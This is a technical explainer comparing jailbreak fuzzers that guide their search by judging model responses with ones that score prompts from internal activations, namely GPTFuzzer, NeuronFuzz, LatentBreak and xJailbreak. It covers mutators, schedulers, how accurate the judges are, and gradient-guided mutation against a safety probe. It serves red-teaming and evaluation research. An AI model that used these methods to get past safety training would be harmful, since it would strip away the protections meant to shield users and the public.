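# Internal activations as the feedback signal in jailbreak fuzzing, compared with judging the model's responses

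## How fuzzing for jailbreaks works

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but some wordings, called jailbreaks, still get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. People first found jailbreaks by hand, which is slow, and an update to the model often makes the old ones useless. Jailbreak fuzzers automate the search. Their method comes from software testing, where fuzzing means running a program on automatically altered inputs and using the result of each run to choose which inputs to alter next.

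Most jailbreak fuzzers get their feedback from the model's response. Some newer ones use its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, before it generates a response. Software testers faced a similar choice years earlier, and their experience explains why someone would want to look inside the model.

### Fuzzing ordinary software

Fuzzing got its name from a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. His team fed random input to Unix utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them. They used a simple criterion, under which a program failed if it crashed or hung and otherwise passed.

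Many later fuzzers alter existing inputs instead of creating new ones from scratch. They work in a loop. A scheduler picks an input from the seed pool, which holds the inputs worth altering. A mutator then changes that input, for instance by flipping bits or splicing two files together. The fuzzer runs the program on the changed input, measures the run, and uses this feedback to decide whether to add the new input to the pool. *SLOPT* (2022) describes how some fuzzers also use the feedback to adjust the scheduler and the mutator.

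If the only feedback is whether the program crashed, almost every run gives the same result, and the search has little to guide it. Coverage feedback fixed much of this by favoring inputs that reach new code, because a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never reaches. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which inspired the first jailbreak fuzzer discussed below, inserts a few instructions at each branch point of the program under test to record which branch followed which, and roughly how often. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which its maintainers now mark as outdated, the fuzzer keeps an input as a seed if its run contains a transition that no earlier run contained, or a clearly different count of a known one. Otherwise it discards the input.

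*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), a blog post by AFL's developer, describes running the fuzzer on a program that reads JPEG images, with a text file containing only the word "hello" as the seed. The program rejected the file. When AFL changed the first byte, the program gave the same error message, apart from the byte it quoted, but the run had taken a slightly different path through the code, so AFL kept the changed file. Changing the second byte of that file took the program further and produced a different error. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image, blank and three pixels wide. An article in the USENIX association's magazine, ;login: (2016), reports that another developer was similarly surprised when AFL mutated a key file in one format into a syntactically valid key file in another.

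AFL's documentation also reports the size of the gain on one program, GNU patch. With a dummy text file as the seed, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code and AFL's method reached 1,765. With a valid seed and simpler mutations, the gap narrowed to 1,101 against 1,452, and AFL's method found the only crash. These are the tool's own figures on one target, so they illustrate the idea more than they prove it. Coverage also did much better at reaching code than at producing crashes. It is a proxy for what the tester wants, and a proxy can improve much more than the goal it stands for.

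According to the blog post, the method stops working when, for example, a program compares a whole password in one step. An attempt with only one wrong character then takes the same path through the program as an attempt with every character wrong, so the fuzzer has no intermediate result to build on.

### From files to prompts

The approach began with *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which applied AFL's loop to language models. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave a revised account of the system at the USENIX Security Symposium, and *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented another fuzzer there a year later. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) uses GPTFuzzer as the baseline to improve on, while *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) keeps GPTFuzzer's scheduler but replaces its feedback with activations. The parts of the loop are still easiest to see in GPTFuzzer.

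A test prompt in this design, called a candidate, combines one payload with one template. The payload is the harmful request. The template is the text around it, typically a scenario with a slot that fits any payload. The payload stays fixed because a fuzzer that could edit it might "succeed" by making the request harmless.

| Part | AFL on ordinary software | GPTFuzzer on a language model |
|---|---|---|
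| Seed pool | Input files | Templates, at first human-written ones |
| Scheduler | Queue that favours small, fast files covering known transitions | Tree search over templates |
| Mutator | Bit flips, insertions, splicing | A language model that rewrites templates |
| Execution | Run the program on the file | Send the candidate to the target model and wait for the response |
| Feedback | New transitions between branches | A judge's verdict on the response, 1 or 0 |

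Random bit flips turn English into gibberish, which is unlikely to get past a model's safety training, so GPTFuzzer uses a second language model as the mutator. This model can write a new template in a similar style, blend two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same instruction and template yield different results each time.

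For the scheduler, Yu and colleagues start from a standard rule for dividing effort between options that have paid off and options that nobody has tried much. Each seed gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward that mutations of this seed have earned, $n$ is the number of times the scheduler has picked it, $N$ is the total number of rounds, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. A seed scores highly if its mutations have earned high rewards or if it has rarely been picked. But one early success can concentrate most of the search on a single family of templates. To prevent this, the designers arranged the templates in a tree, with each mutant below its parent, and applied a version of this score at every fork on the way down. They also let the search stop at random partway down, so that older templates are picked again,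 and reduced the reward for successes deep in one branch.

The fuzzer gets its feedback from a classifier that judges the model's responses. The team labelled 7,700 responses by hand and trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, to reproduce the labels. The labels have four grades: full refusal, partial refusal (the model plays the role the template assigns but withholds the content), partial compliance and full compliance. The classifier counts both kinds of refusal as 0 and both kinds of compliance as 1. When the fuzzer tries a template on a batch of payloads, the reward is the share that succeed. The fuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest.

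Yu and colleagues say that their system has no counterpart to code coverage. They assume the target model is outside the tester's control, so they can assess only its responses. This is black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also has the model's weights and can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Software testers call a tool like AFL grey-box because it monitors a run lightly without analysing the whole program. Reading activations during a run is similar, but it requires the weights, so Xu and colleagues call their fuzzer white-box.

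### What a model computes before it writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, contains an attention step, which updates each token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's numbers separately. The lists passed between layers are called hidden states. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, usually in the feed-forward network, that produces one number for each token. After the last layer, an output component converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token (*FlowSpec*, 2025).

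A language model responds to a prompt in two phases, prefill and decoding. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains that during prefill, the model runs all the prompt tokens through every layer in one parallel pass before it produces the first token of the response. During decoding, it appends each new token to the sequence and runs another pass to get the next one, until it produces a token that marks the end. These passes run one at a time because each needs the token from the previous pass.

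A refusal of 200 tokens therefore takes the prefill pass and 199 decoding passes. Each decoding pass takes less computation than prefill because it handles only one new token and reuses stored results for the earlier ones, but it uses the hardware less efficiently. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory access. Processing many candidates together recovers some of the lost efficiency. A fuzzer that judges responses has to run decoding on every candidate, including those with no chance of working, and then run the judge.

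The model computes all the hidden states and neuron outputs for the prompt during prefill, so a tester with the weights can copy them without generating a response. These activations depend only on the prompt. Decoding usually involves some random choice, so the same prompt, with the same prefill activations, may get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A score computed from those activations can at best track how likely the model is to refuse, but it cannot predict what the model will write on a particular run.

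### Counting successes

Xu and colleagues compare fuzzers using a few measures that they adapt from LLM-Fuzzer. Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if template $j$ succeeds with payload $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the number of payloads.

- The discovery rate is the share of payloads for which the fuzzer finds at least one successful template within its budget: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j J_{ij}$, with $j$ running over everything it found.
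- The attack success rate belongs to a single template $j$. It is the share of payloads on which that template succeeds, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_{ij}$.
- The success rate of a set of five templates is the share of payloads on which at least one of the five succeeds.
- Responses per discovery is the average number of responses that the target model generates up to the first confirmed success, including the response that confirms it.
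- Time per discovery is the average time to that first confirmed success, with mutation, scoring and judging included.

The discovery rate and the attack success rate can differ widely. If a fuzzer finds 100 templates for 100 payloads, and each template works only on its own payload, the discovery rate is 100%. Yet each template has an attack success rate of 1%, and any five together reach 5%. A high discovery rate means that each request has some template that works on it, whereas a high attack success rate means that one template works on many requests, which is more worrying if the template spreads.

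Xu and colleagues average the two efficiency measures only over payloads on which the fuzzer succeeded, so a fuzzer that succeeds only on easy payloads can look efficient. Their list of what the measured time includes also does not mention the one-time training of the classifier that reads the activations. All of these measures depend on $J_{ij}$, which someone has to determine from the response text, so a fuzzer that uses activations in place of a judge during the search still needs a judge for the final count.

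### Ten refusals

In a hypothetical case, a tester has one payload and a model with strong safety training, and no template has worked so far. The fuzzer writes ten new templates, puts the payload into each and sends the ten candidates to the model. The model refuses all ten in nearly the same words. Judges can make mistakes, but here the judge correctly gives all ten responses a score of zero.

GPTFuzzer discards all ten templates and records them only in the visit counts of the seeds they came from. Every average reward $\bar{r}$ is still zero, so the first term of the scheduler's score is zero too, and the scheduler picks the seed with the fewest visits. The tree search therefore just rotates through the seeds. A larger budget allows more attempts, each requiring a full response, but does not make them better targeted.

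The ten prompts differ, however, and so do the activations they produce. Xu and colleagues argue that one refused template may barely affect the model's safety behaviour while another weakens it substantially, even though the model still refuses. The JPEG reader's second rejection was similar, since the program gave the same verdict but followed a different path to it. AFL can recognise a new branch transition by checking its record of earlier ones, but a shift across thousands of neuron outputs is harder to interpret. Someone has to establish which shifts bring a prompt closer to success and which merely reflect different wording. If activations can rank the ten refusals by how close each came to success, the fuzzer can mutate the highest-ranked templates next.

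## Studies of response judges: what the output text tells a fuzzer

The judge made no mistakes on the ten refusals, but real judges make quite a few. Each mistake can mislead a fuzzer, because the fuzzer uses the judge's verdict to choose which templates to keep.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. A response counts as a success if it doesn't open with one of them. This check takes almost no compute, but a response can avoid the listed phrases and still contain nothing useful, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

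Some judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa model and the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to decide whether a response carries out a described behaviour. Guard models such as Llama Guard are also classifiers, but they are built for moderation and detect harmful content in general, which is slightly different from detecting whether a response fulfils a request. A response can be abusive without answering the request, or answer it in full while staying polite and neutral.

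Many recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. The judge in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, gives a single yes or no. StrongREJECT and JADES are more structured. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal and then grades the answer, while JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. Some fuzzers have their own judges, such as PAPILLON's two-level judge and the rule-based judge that TemplateFuzz learns.

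People can also read the responses. This is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use human labels as the reference for measuring automated judges.

### Agreement with people

The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that a judge counts as successes. The false-negative rate is the share of real successes that it misses. Several studies from 2026 report one or both. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compares a keyword rule and GPT-4 with the majority vote of three experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* tests a combination of three evaluators on responses from models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *ATTCK-R* validates the language model that both steers its attack and scores it, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* validates the ensemble behind an industry benchmark. Mu ran six judges on the same two sets of labelled responses, and the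 table includes the one that was most accurate on the larger set.

| Study | Judge | Labelled responses | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | Refusal keywords | 100 | 62.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | GPT-4 | 100 | 92.0% | 4.8% | 13.2% |
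| Mu | JADES | 400 | 92.3% | 5.8% | – |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Three evaluators | 600 | 89.0% | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *ATTCK-R* | GPT-OSS-20B | 300 | – | about 12% | about 15% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Ensemble | – | – | 37.9% | 16.4% |

The keyword rule and GPT-4 judged the same 100 responses, so their results can be compared directly. The published rates are consistent with 38 successes and 62 failures. On that split, each judge missed five of the successes, but the keyword rule counted 33 of the failures as successes, while GPT-4 counted only three.

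Comparisons between studies are less reliable because the studies judge different responses and prioritize avoiding different errors. The MLCommons team tuned its ensemble to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to produce more false alarms. That ensemble still had the best balance of those the team tried, but the team advises against treating the resulting success rates as precise. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* rarely produce false alarms, but they miss nearly a quarter of real successes overall and a third of those in biology.

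When successes are rare, a poor judge can still agree with people on most responses. Mu's second set contains 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people counted only 73 as successes. A judge that rejected everything would agree with people 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5%, but its other scores imply that 30 of the 85 responses it accepted were failures. JADES and StrongREJECT did much better on both sets. Mu used the same general-purpose model for every judge that needs one, so these results compare the judges' procedures rather than the tools as people normally use them.

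Human labels are imperfect too. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed with each other on 76.0% of 288 responses, while GPT-5-mini agreed with one of them on 82.3% and the other on 81.2%. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93.43% of 700 responses. The gap between the two studies is probably partly due to how the researchers picked the responses, since the 288 were an even mix of harmful and harmless outputs. Either way, no judge can match human labels much more closely than people match each other.

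### How a search collects mistakes

For a fuzzer, the most important number is the share of accepted candidates that really succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of all candidates that succeed, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. Then

$$\text{share of accepted candidates that are real} = \frac{(1-\beta)\,p}{(1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)}$$

With GPT-4's rates from the table, 92% of the candidates it accepts are real jailbreaks if 40% of all candidates succeed. If only 1% succeed, the figure drops to 15%, because the judge's rates stay the same but there are far more failures per success for it to accept by mistake.

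This calculation probably overstates the problem for a model that refuses in plain words, because those refusals are easy to recognise. But jailbreak templates often ask for stories, encoded text or other unusual formats, and the MLCommons team found that responses to adversarial prompts are harder to judge, especially when they contain such formats.

The same arithmetic affects reported success rates. *ATTCK-R* puts the error from its judge at about ±0.025. Given the false positive and false negative rates it reports, the error stays that small only when roughly 35 to 54% of attempts really succeed. At a true success rate of 5%, the judge would report about 16%.

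A longer search also makes it more likely that the judge will accept a failed response. Suppose each failed response had an independent 2.3% chance of being accepted, the lowest rate in the table. After 100 failed responses, the chance of at least one false success would be 90%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the responses that such searches collect. The study ran five attacks on four open models and used a version of StrongREJECT to pick out responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, they judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five were false positives. The percentages printed beside those counts are swapped, but the paper also says that ratings become less frequent towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.

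Four other judges then assessed a balanced sample of these responses and did only slightly better than chance. This understates how accurate judges are in general, because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals. But a fuzzer builds its seed pool from accepted responses, so these are the right responses to study. The result also suggests that a second judge is a weak check on the first. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. On responses that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

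This problem was worst for Best-of-N, an attack that makes random character changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In the paper's leading example, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of accepted responses that people confirmed.

A judge's false positives could hurt a fuzzer more than Best-of-N, because a fuzzer goes on to mutate the templates it has accepted. If a template asks for a format that the judge misreads, many of its mutants will ask for it too, and the scheduler will reward them all. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) offers some evidence that format matters this much. On attacks that use encodings or code, a guard model inflated apparent success by 41–68% compared with a judge that checks whether the response completes the request. False negatives make the fuzzer discard good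 templates. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that left a response just as harmful raised a judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24.

One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. A fuzzer could do the same before adding a template to its pool, but it would need more responses.

### Grading the answer

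StrongREJECT is the most useful rubric to know in detail, since Xu and colleagues use it to check the quality of what NeuronFuzz elicits. The grader, GPT-5.5 in their case, first decides whether the response is a refusal. If it isn't, the grader rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $c$ is convincingness and $s$ is specificity. Every refusal therefore gets 0. A non-refusal with the lowest ratings also gets 0, and one with the highest gets 1.

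Roughly three in ten of the responses in Xu and colleagues' study were refusals, if their convincingness and specificity ratings cover only non-refusals. Averaged over five models, those ratings are 4.27 and 4.23, which give a non-refusal a score of (4.27 + 4.23 − 2) / 8, or about 0.81. Refusals score 0, which would bring the average down to the reported 0.558. The same calculation for each model gives 14% refusals on Gemma-3-4B and 47% on Gemma-4-E4B.

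The paper doesn't make clear whether this reading is right. Its main text describes the scores as measuring "successful responses", while its appendix describes an average over "evaluated responses", and neither passage specifies which responses the two ratings cover. If every response had been a confirmed success, GPT-5.5 would have classed nearly a third of them as refusals, a serious conflict between judges. Another result makes it more likely that the average score covers every response to the template, refusals included. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation implies that 67% of responses were non-refusals, and in a separate test the template optimised on that model succeeded on 67% of payloads. This is only one model, so the match could be a coincidence.

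On this reading, 0.558 reflects both how often the template works and how good the answers are when it does, while 0.81 reflects only the quality of those answers.

### How sparse is response feedback?

Xu and colleagues call response feedback sparse because most candidates get the same verdict, but their data show how much this depends on the model. They put 4,000 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and recorded how often each of five models complied. If each candidate succeeds or fails independently, those rates determine the chance that all ten candidates in a batch fail.

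| Model | Successful candidates | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.75% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.35% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 14.20% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.20% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.35% | 97% |

The claim holds on the last two models, where a yes-or-no judge usually gives the fuzzer no useful feedback. But on Gemma-3-4B, almost every batch contains both successes and failures. GPTFuzzer's reward for a batch of payloads also becomes graded as soon as some of them succeed.

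The text can provide finer feedback than yes or no, but a graded judge doesn't always help. StrongREJECT would score all ten refusals in the earlier example 0, because it gives higher scores only when the model doesn't refuse. A useful scale would have to distinguish between refusals. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale that did, with explicit refusals at level 1 and responses that seem to engage but avoid the request at level 2. GPTFuzzer's training labels also separated two kinds of refusal, but its verdicts don't. Mastermind, another of the newer systems, uses a severity score. Even the best scale can barely separate refusals if the model words them all nearly the same way.

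A fuzzer can also generate several responses to the same prompt and measure the fraction that comply. This rate is a fairly stable property of the prompt and the model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of small models that shared a pretraining run and had received the same safety training with the examples in a different order. The study took 20 responses per prompt from each model, and after correction for sampling noise, the paired models' rates correlated at 0.984. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) generated up to 300 responses for each random variation of a request. A statistical model that gave each variation its own probability of success fitted the data well.

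Judging responses can reveal a prompt's success rate, but it takes many responses when successes are rare. A prompt with a 1% success rate has about an 82% chance of producing no successes in 20 responses, and one with a 5% rate has about a 36% chance. Telling the two apart reliably takes far more than 20 responses.

Token probabilities provide a graded signal with less computation. GCG and AutoDAN, two attacks that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, measure how likely the model is to begin its response with an agreeable phrase. That likelihood can differ between prompts that all end in refusal. As with activations, the tester can compute it without generating a response, but this requires access to the model's token probabilities. The weakness of this signal, according to Xu and colleagues, is that recent models may begin agreeably, or reason at length, and still not produce anything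 harmful.

There is little evidence that finer feedback improves a search. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model reads each response and revises the prompt, finds jailbreaks on models that nearly always refuse, but it differs from a fuzzer in much more than its feedback. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a variant of GCG that optimises for a judge's score, and human ratings of harmfulness stayed mostly flat during the optimisation. But people rated only responses that a judge had already accepted, so the ratings can't show whether the attack was producing more accepted responses. Xu and colleagues replace activation feedback with response feedback in one experiment, but they use yes-or-no labels, so the experiment doesn't test graded feedback.

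### What only the text can show

A tester can't tell whether an answer is harmful, correct or usable until the model has written it.

Even then, judges don't establish whether a response's instructions are correct. Fluent, invented instructions can score well on StrongREJECT because they can be convincing and specific. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated compliance, and they could count malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. The paper also cites earlier work in which many supposed jailbreaks turned out to be hallucinated or useless, and other work in which models gave deliberately false answers that only sounded harmful. Someone with the relevant expertise has to check whether the instructions are correct.

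NeuronFuzz's successes are confirmed by two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Human annotators decide only when the guards disagree, so they never see the responses that both guards misjudge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such errors could be common among accepted responses. The human evaluation in *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. Xu and colleagues don't report how often their guards disagreed or how well the pair matched human labels.

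NeuronFuzz has an advantage here because it generates a response only for the final check, which gives the guards few chances to count a failed jailbreak as a success. They have many more chances when a fuzzer judges hundreds of responses before its first success. When both methods use the same guards for the final count, false positives are more likely to inflate the discovery rate of the response-based fuzzer.

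## How activations are turned into a score for a prompt

NeuronFuzz ranks candidates with a probe, a small classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on activations. The probe turns the outputs of many neurons into one number between 0 and 1, called the safety alarm score. A higher score means the activations look more like those of a harmful request. NeuronFuzz searches for templates that lower the score.

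### Reading the prompt

To score a candidate, NeuronFuzz runs the prefill pass and records neuron outputs from the feed-forward network in every layer. These are the outputs of the gate and up projections, which the network then combines. Each output of either projection counts as one neuron.

A long prompt yields more of these outputs than a short one, but a classifier needs a fixed number of inputs. NeuronFuzz therefore keeps only the highest value that each neuron reaches anywhere in the prompt, a step called max pooling. This also suits jailbreak prompts, because the harmful request may be one sentence inside a template of several hundred words, and averaging over all tokens would dilute a neuron's reaction to that sentence. But max pooling discards the position of the peak, so a neuron that peaks on an alarming word in the template looks the same as one that peaks on the harmful request.

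NeuronFuzz also leaves out the tokens that the chat format adds around the user's text, which Xu and colleagues regard as noise.

### Separating the payload from the template

Jailbreak templates have a distinctive style. Many set up a role-play or tell the model not to refuse. If only the harmful training examples used such templates, the probe could classify the examples correctly from the template alone, without using the request. If none of the examples used a template, the training data would lack the only kind of prompt that the probe scores during fuzzing.

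Xu and colleagues address this by creating pairs of prompts that place a harmful payload, labeled 1, and a benign one, labeled 0, in the same template. Because the template is the same, the probe has to rely on the payload to tell the two prompts apart. The team made 1,000 pairs from ten templates that it kept out of the fuzzing experiments. It added these pairs to 14,000 prompts without templates, so only one training example in eight has a template.

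Pairing removes one shortcut, but the probe may still have partly learned to recognize prompts from safety datasets. The harmful prompts without templates come from two such datasets, while the benign ones come from three general collections of questions and instructions, so the two groups probably differ in topic and tone as well as in harm. Benign requests with alarming wording would be a harder test.

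### Choosing the neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has more than 900,000 of these neuron outputs, but the training set has only 16,000 examples, so some neurons will separate harmful from benign prompts by chance. Those neurons would differ in another sample of prompts.

To find neurons that don't depend on the sample, Xu and colleagues fit a simple linear classifier many times, each time on a different random part of the training data. In each run they keep the neurons with the largest coefficients, whether positive or negative. For neuron $j$, let $n_j^+$ and $n_j^-$ be the number of runs that kept it with a positive and a negative coefficient, and let $B$ be the total number of runs. Then

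$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{n_j^+ + n_j^-}{B}, \qquad \text{sign consistency} = \frac{\max(n_j^+,\, n_j^-)}{n_j^+ + n_j^-}$$

Suppose two neurons are each selected in 40 of 50 runs, so both have a selection rate of 0.80. The first has a positive coefficient in 39 of those 40 runs, so its sign consistency is 0.975. The second has a positive coefficient in 23 and a negative one in 17, for a consistency of 0.575. The second neuron is regularly useful for classification, but it indicates harm in some runs and harmlessness in others, so its contribution to a score would depend on the sample.

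NeuronFuzz keeps a neuron only if both measures are high and the usual sign is positive, meaning that more activation pushes the classifier towards "harmful". It drops neurons that consistently indicate harmlessness, so the score is designed to register weaker evidence of harm and largely leaves out evidence that a request is innocent.

### From neurons to one number

The remaining neurons operate on different scales, so NeuronFuzz first standardises each one. It subtracts the neuron's average in the training data and divides by its standard deviation. The result, $z_j$, measures how unusual the neuron's peak is. The alarm score is then

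$$S = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each neuron and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

Some of the selected neurons still carry the same information. Without a restraint, training could give one of them a large positive weight and its near-duplicate a large negative one, and the score would swing whenever the two differed slightly. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty, known as Elastic Net, to the error that training tries to reduce:

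$$\lambda\left(\rho\sum_j |w_j| + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\rho$ divides it between the two sums. The sum of absolute values pushes the weights of uninformative neurons to exactly zero, while the sum of squares spreads weight evenly over neurons whose activations are correlated.

Xu and colleagues compared this classifier with four others on three models and chose it because its scores tracked jailbreak success most closely. Judged responses therefore influenced the design, although the training labels describe only the payloads. The correlation they report for the finished score may be slightly inflated, because they used the same analysis to choose the classifier.

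Building the score takes about 18.5 minutes per model on average, nearly all of it spent recording activations and selecting neurons. A tester can then reuse the score for every payload and template on that model.

Max pooling with positive weights can miss the effect of template text placed after the payload. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so this text can't change the payload's activations. Extra tokens can raise a neuron's maximum but never lower it. If all the weights are positive, text after the payload therefore can't bring the score below what the prompt would get if it ended with the payload, even if that text makes the model much less likely to refuse.

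### Two refusals with different scores

Candidates A and B are two of the ten refused candidates from the earlier example, which all contained the same payload. In this simplified illustration, the probe uses only three neurons and all the numbers are invented. In the training data, neuron 1 has an average peak of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It peaks at 2.6 in candidate A, so its standardised value is (2.6 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 1.2. In candidate B it peaks at 2.2, which gives 0.4.

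| | Weight | A: standardised value | A: contribution | B: standardised value | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Constant $b$ | | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 | | 0.5 |
| Alarm score | | | **0.95** | | **0.62** |

A response judge would give both candidates a score of 0. NeuronFuzz uses the negative of the alarm score as its reward, so A gets −0.95 and B gets −0.62. It adds both to the search tree, whereas GPTFuzzer would have discarded them. The scheduler then becomes more likely to return to B.

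Small differences between scores can still have little effect on which template is picked. If the sums had been 8 and 6, the scores would have been 0.9997 and 0.9975. The order is the same, but the scheduler's bonus for rarely picked templates could easily outweigh a gap of 0.002.

Both candidates contain the same harmful payload, so a perfect detector of harmful payloads would give both a score of 1, and the fuzzer would have no basis for choosing between them. The score is useful for the search only when a template makes it inaccurate. Xu and colleagues interpret a drop in the score as a sign that the template has weakened the model's recognition of harm. But the template may only have disturbed the neurons that the probe reads, while the rest of the model recognises the harm as well as before. The score alone isn't enough to tell which has happened. The main support for their interpretation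 is that candidates with lower scores succeeded more often on the models they tested.

### Using the score to decide where to mutate

A judge's verdict gives no indication of which part of a template to change. The alarm score does, because it is differentiable. A tester can calculate how much the score would change if the numbers representing one token changed slightly. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, then the sensitivity of the score to that token is

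$$g_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert = S(1-S)\left\lVert \frac{\partial (w \cdot z)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

The first expression is Xu and colleagues' definition, and the second follows from the chain rule. The factor $S(1-S)$ is tiny when the score is close to 1, but it is the same for every token, so it doesn't change which tokens rank highest. The gradient can therefore still identify promising positions in a candidate that the scheduler can barely distinguish from its neighbours.

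NeuronFuzz mutates mostly the template positions where $g_t$ is largest. A separate fill-in-the-blank language model generates wording that fits the context.

The gradient only suggests which words to change. Its size doesn't indicate whether a particular change would raise or lower the score. The gradient also describes the effect of tiny adjustments to an embedding, while replacing a word changes the embedding by a large amount. NeuronFuzz therefore has to run prefill on each new candidate to find its actual score. Calculating the gradient adds a backward pass through the model, which scoring alone doesn't need.

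A search that follows a gradient is also good at finding a probe's weaknesses, so some mutations may lower the score without making the model any more likely to comply. The final check on the response should keep these from being counted as jailbreaks. A misleading score therefore mostly causes NeuronFuzz to miss real ones.

### Distance and position as rewards

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal. The method runs a set of harmless prompts through the target model, records the hidden state at one layer for each, and averages these to get a centre, $\mu$. The score for a new prompt $p$ is the distance from its hidden state $h(p)$ to this centre, $\lVert h(p) - \mu \rVert$, and the attack tries to make this smaller.

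LatentBreak replaces words in the harmful request itself instead of using a template. It accepts a replacement only if the distance falls and a language model judges that the intent is unchanged. It relies heavily on this judge to reject rewordings that merely make the request harmless. GPTFuzzer avoids this problem by keeping the request fixed. LatentBreak also generates a response after each round of replacements, and a second judge decides whether the attack has succeeded and can stop.

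Mura and colleagues tested every layer, looking for high attack success and a wide gap between harmful and harmless prompts. The last layer was best for seven of 13 models. Vicuna-13B was the only model whose best layer was in the first half of the network.

The distance to $\mu$ weights every direction equally, so a prompt can be far away because of its topic or style. NeuronFuzz instead learns from labelled examples which neurons matter. In plots of two models, successful prompts from three other attacks formed compact clusters nearer the harmless prompts, while LatentBreak's own successful prompts had barely moved. Mura and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and think prompt length may partly explain the pattern, since the other attacks add far more text. If the pattern holds, a prompt can succeed without getting close to $\mu$. Even so, on all seven models where they compared the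 two, distance guided the search better than the likelihood that the response would open agreeably.

*xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025) attacks models as black boxes, so it takes its signal from a helper model instead of the target's activations. The helper is a version of Llama-3-8B modified to comply with harmful requests. It rewrites each prompt, and its last layer provides the embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole prompt.

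The reward depends on where a prompt lies between two groups. Let $H$ be the centre of 100 harmful prompts, $B$ the centre of 100 benign ones, $M$ the midpoint between them and $N$ the new prompt. Its position is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2\,(B-H)\cdot(N-M)}{\lVert B-H \rVert^2}$$

The score is −1 at the centre of the harmful group, 0 at the midpoint and 1 at the centre of the benign group. The two groups of prompts have similar wording but opposite intent, so the direction between their centres should reflect intent more than vocabulary. This avoids a weakness in NeuronFuzz's training data.

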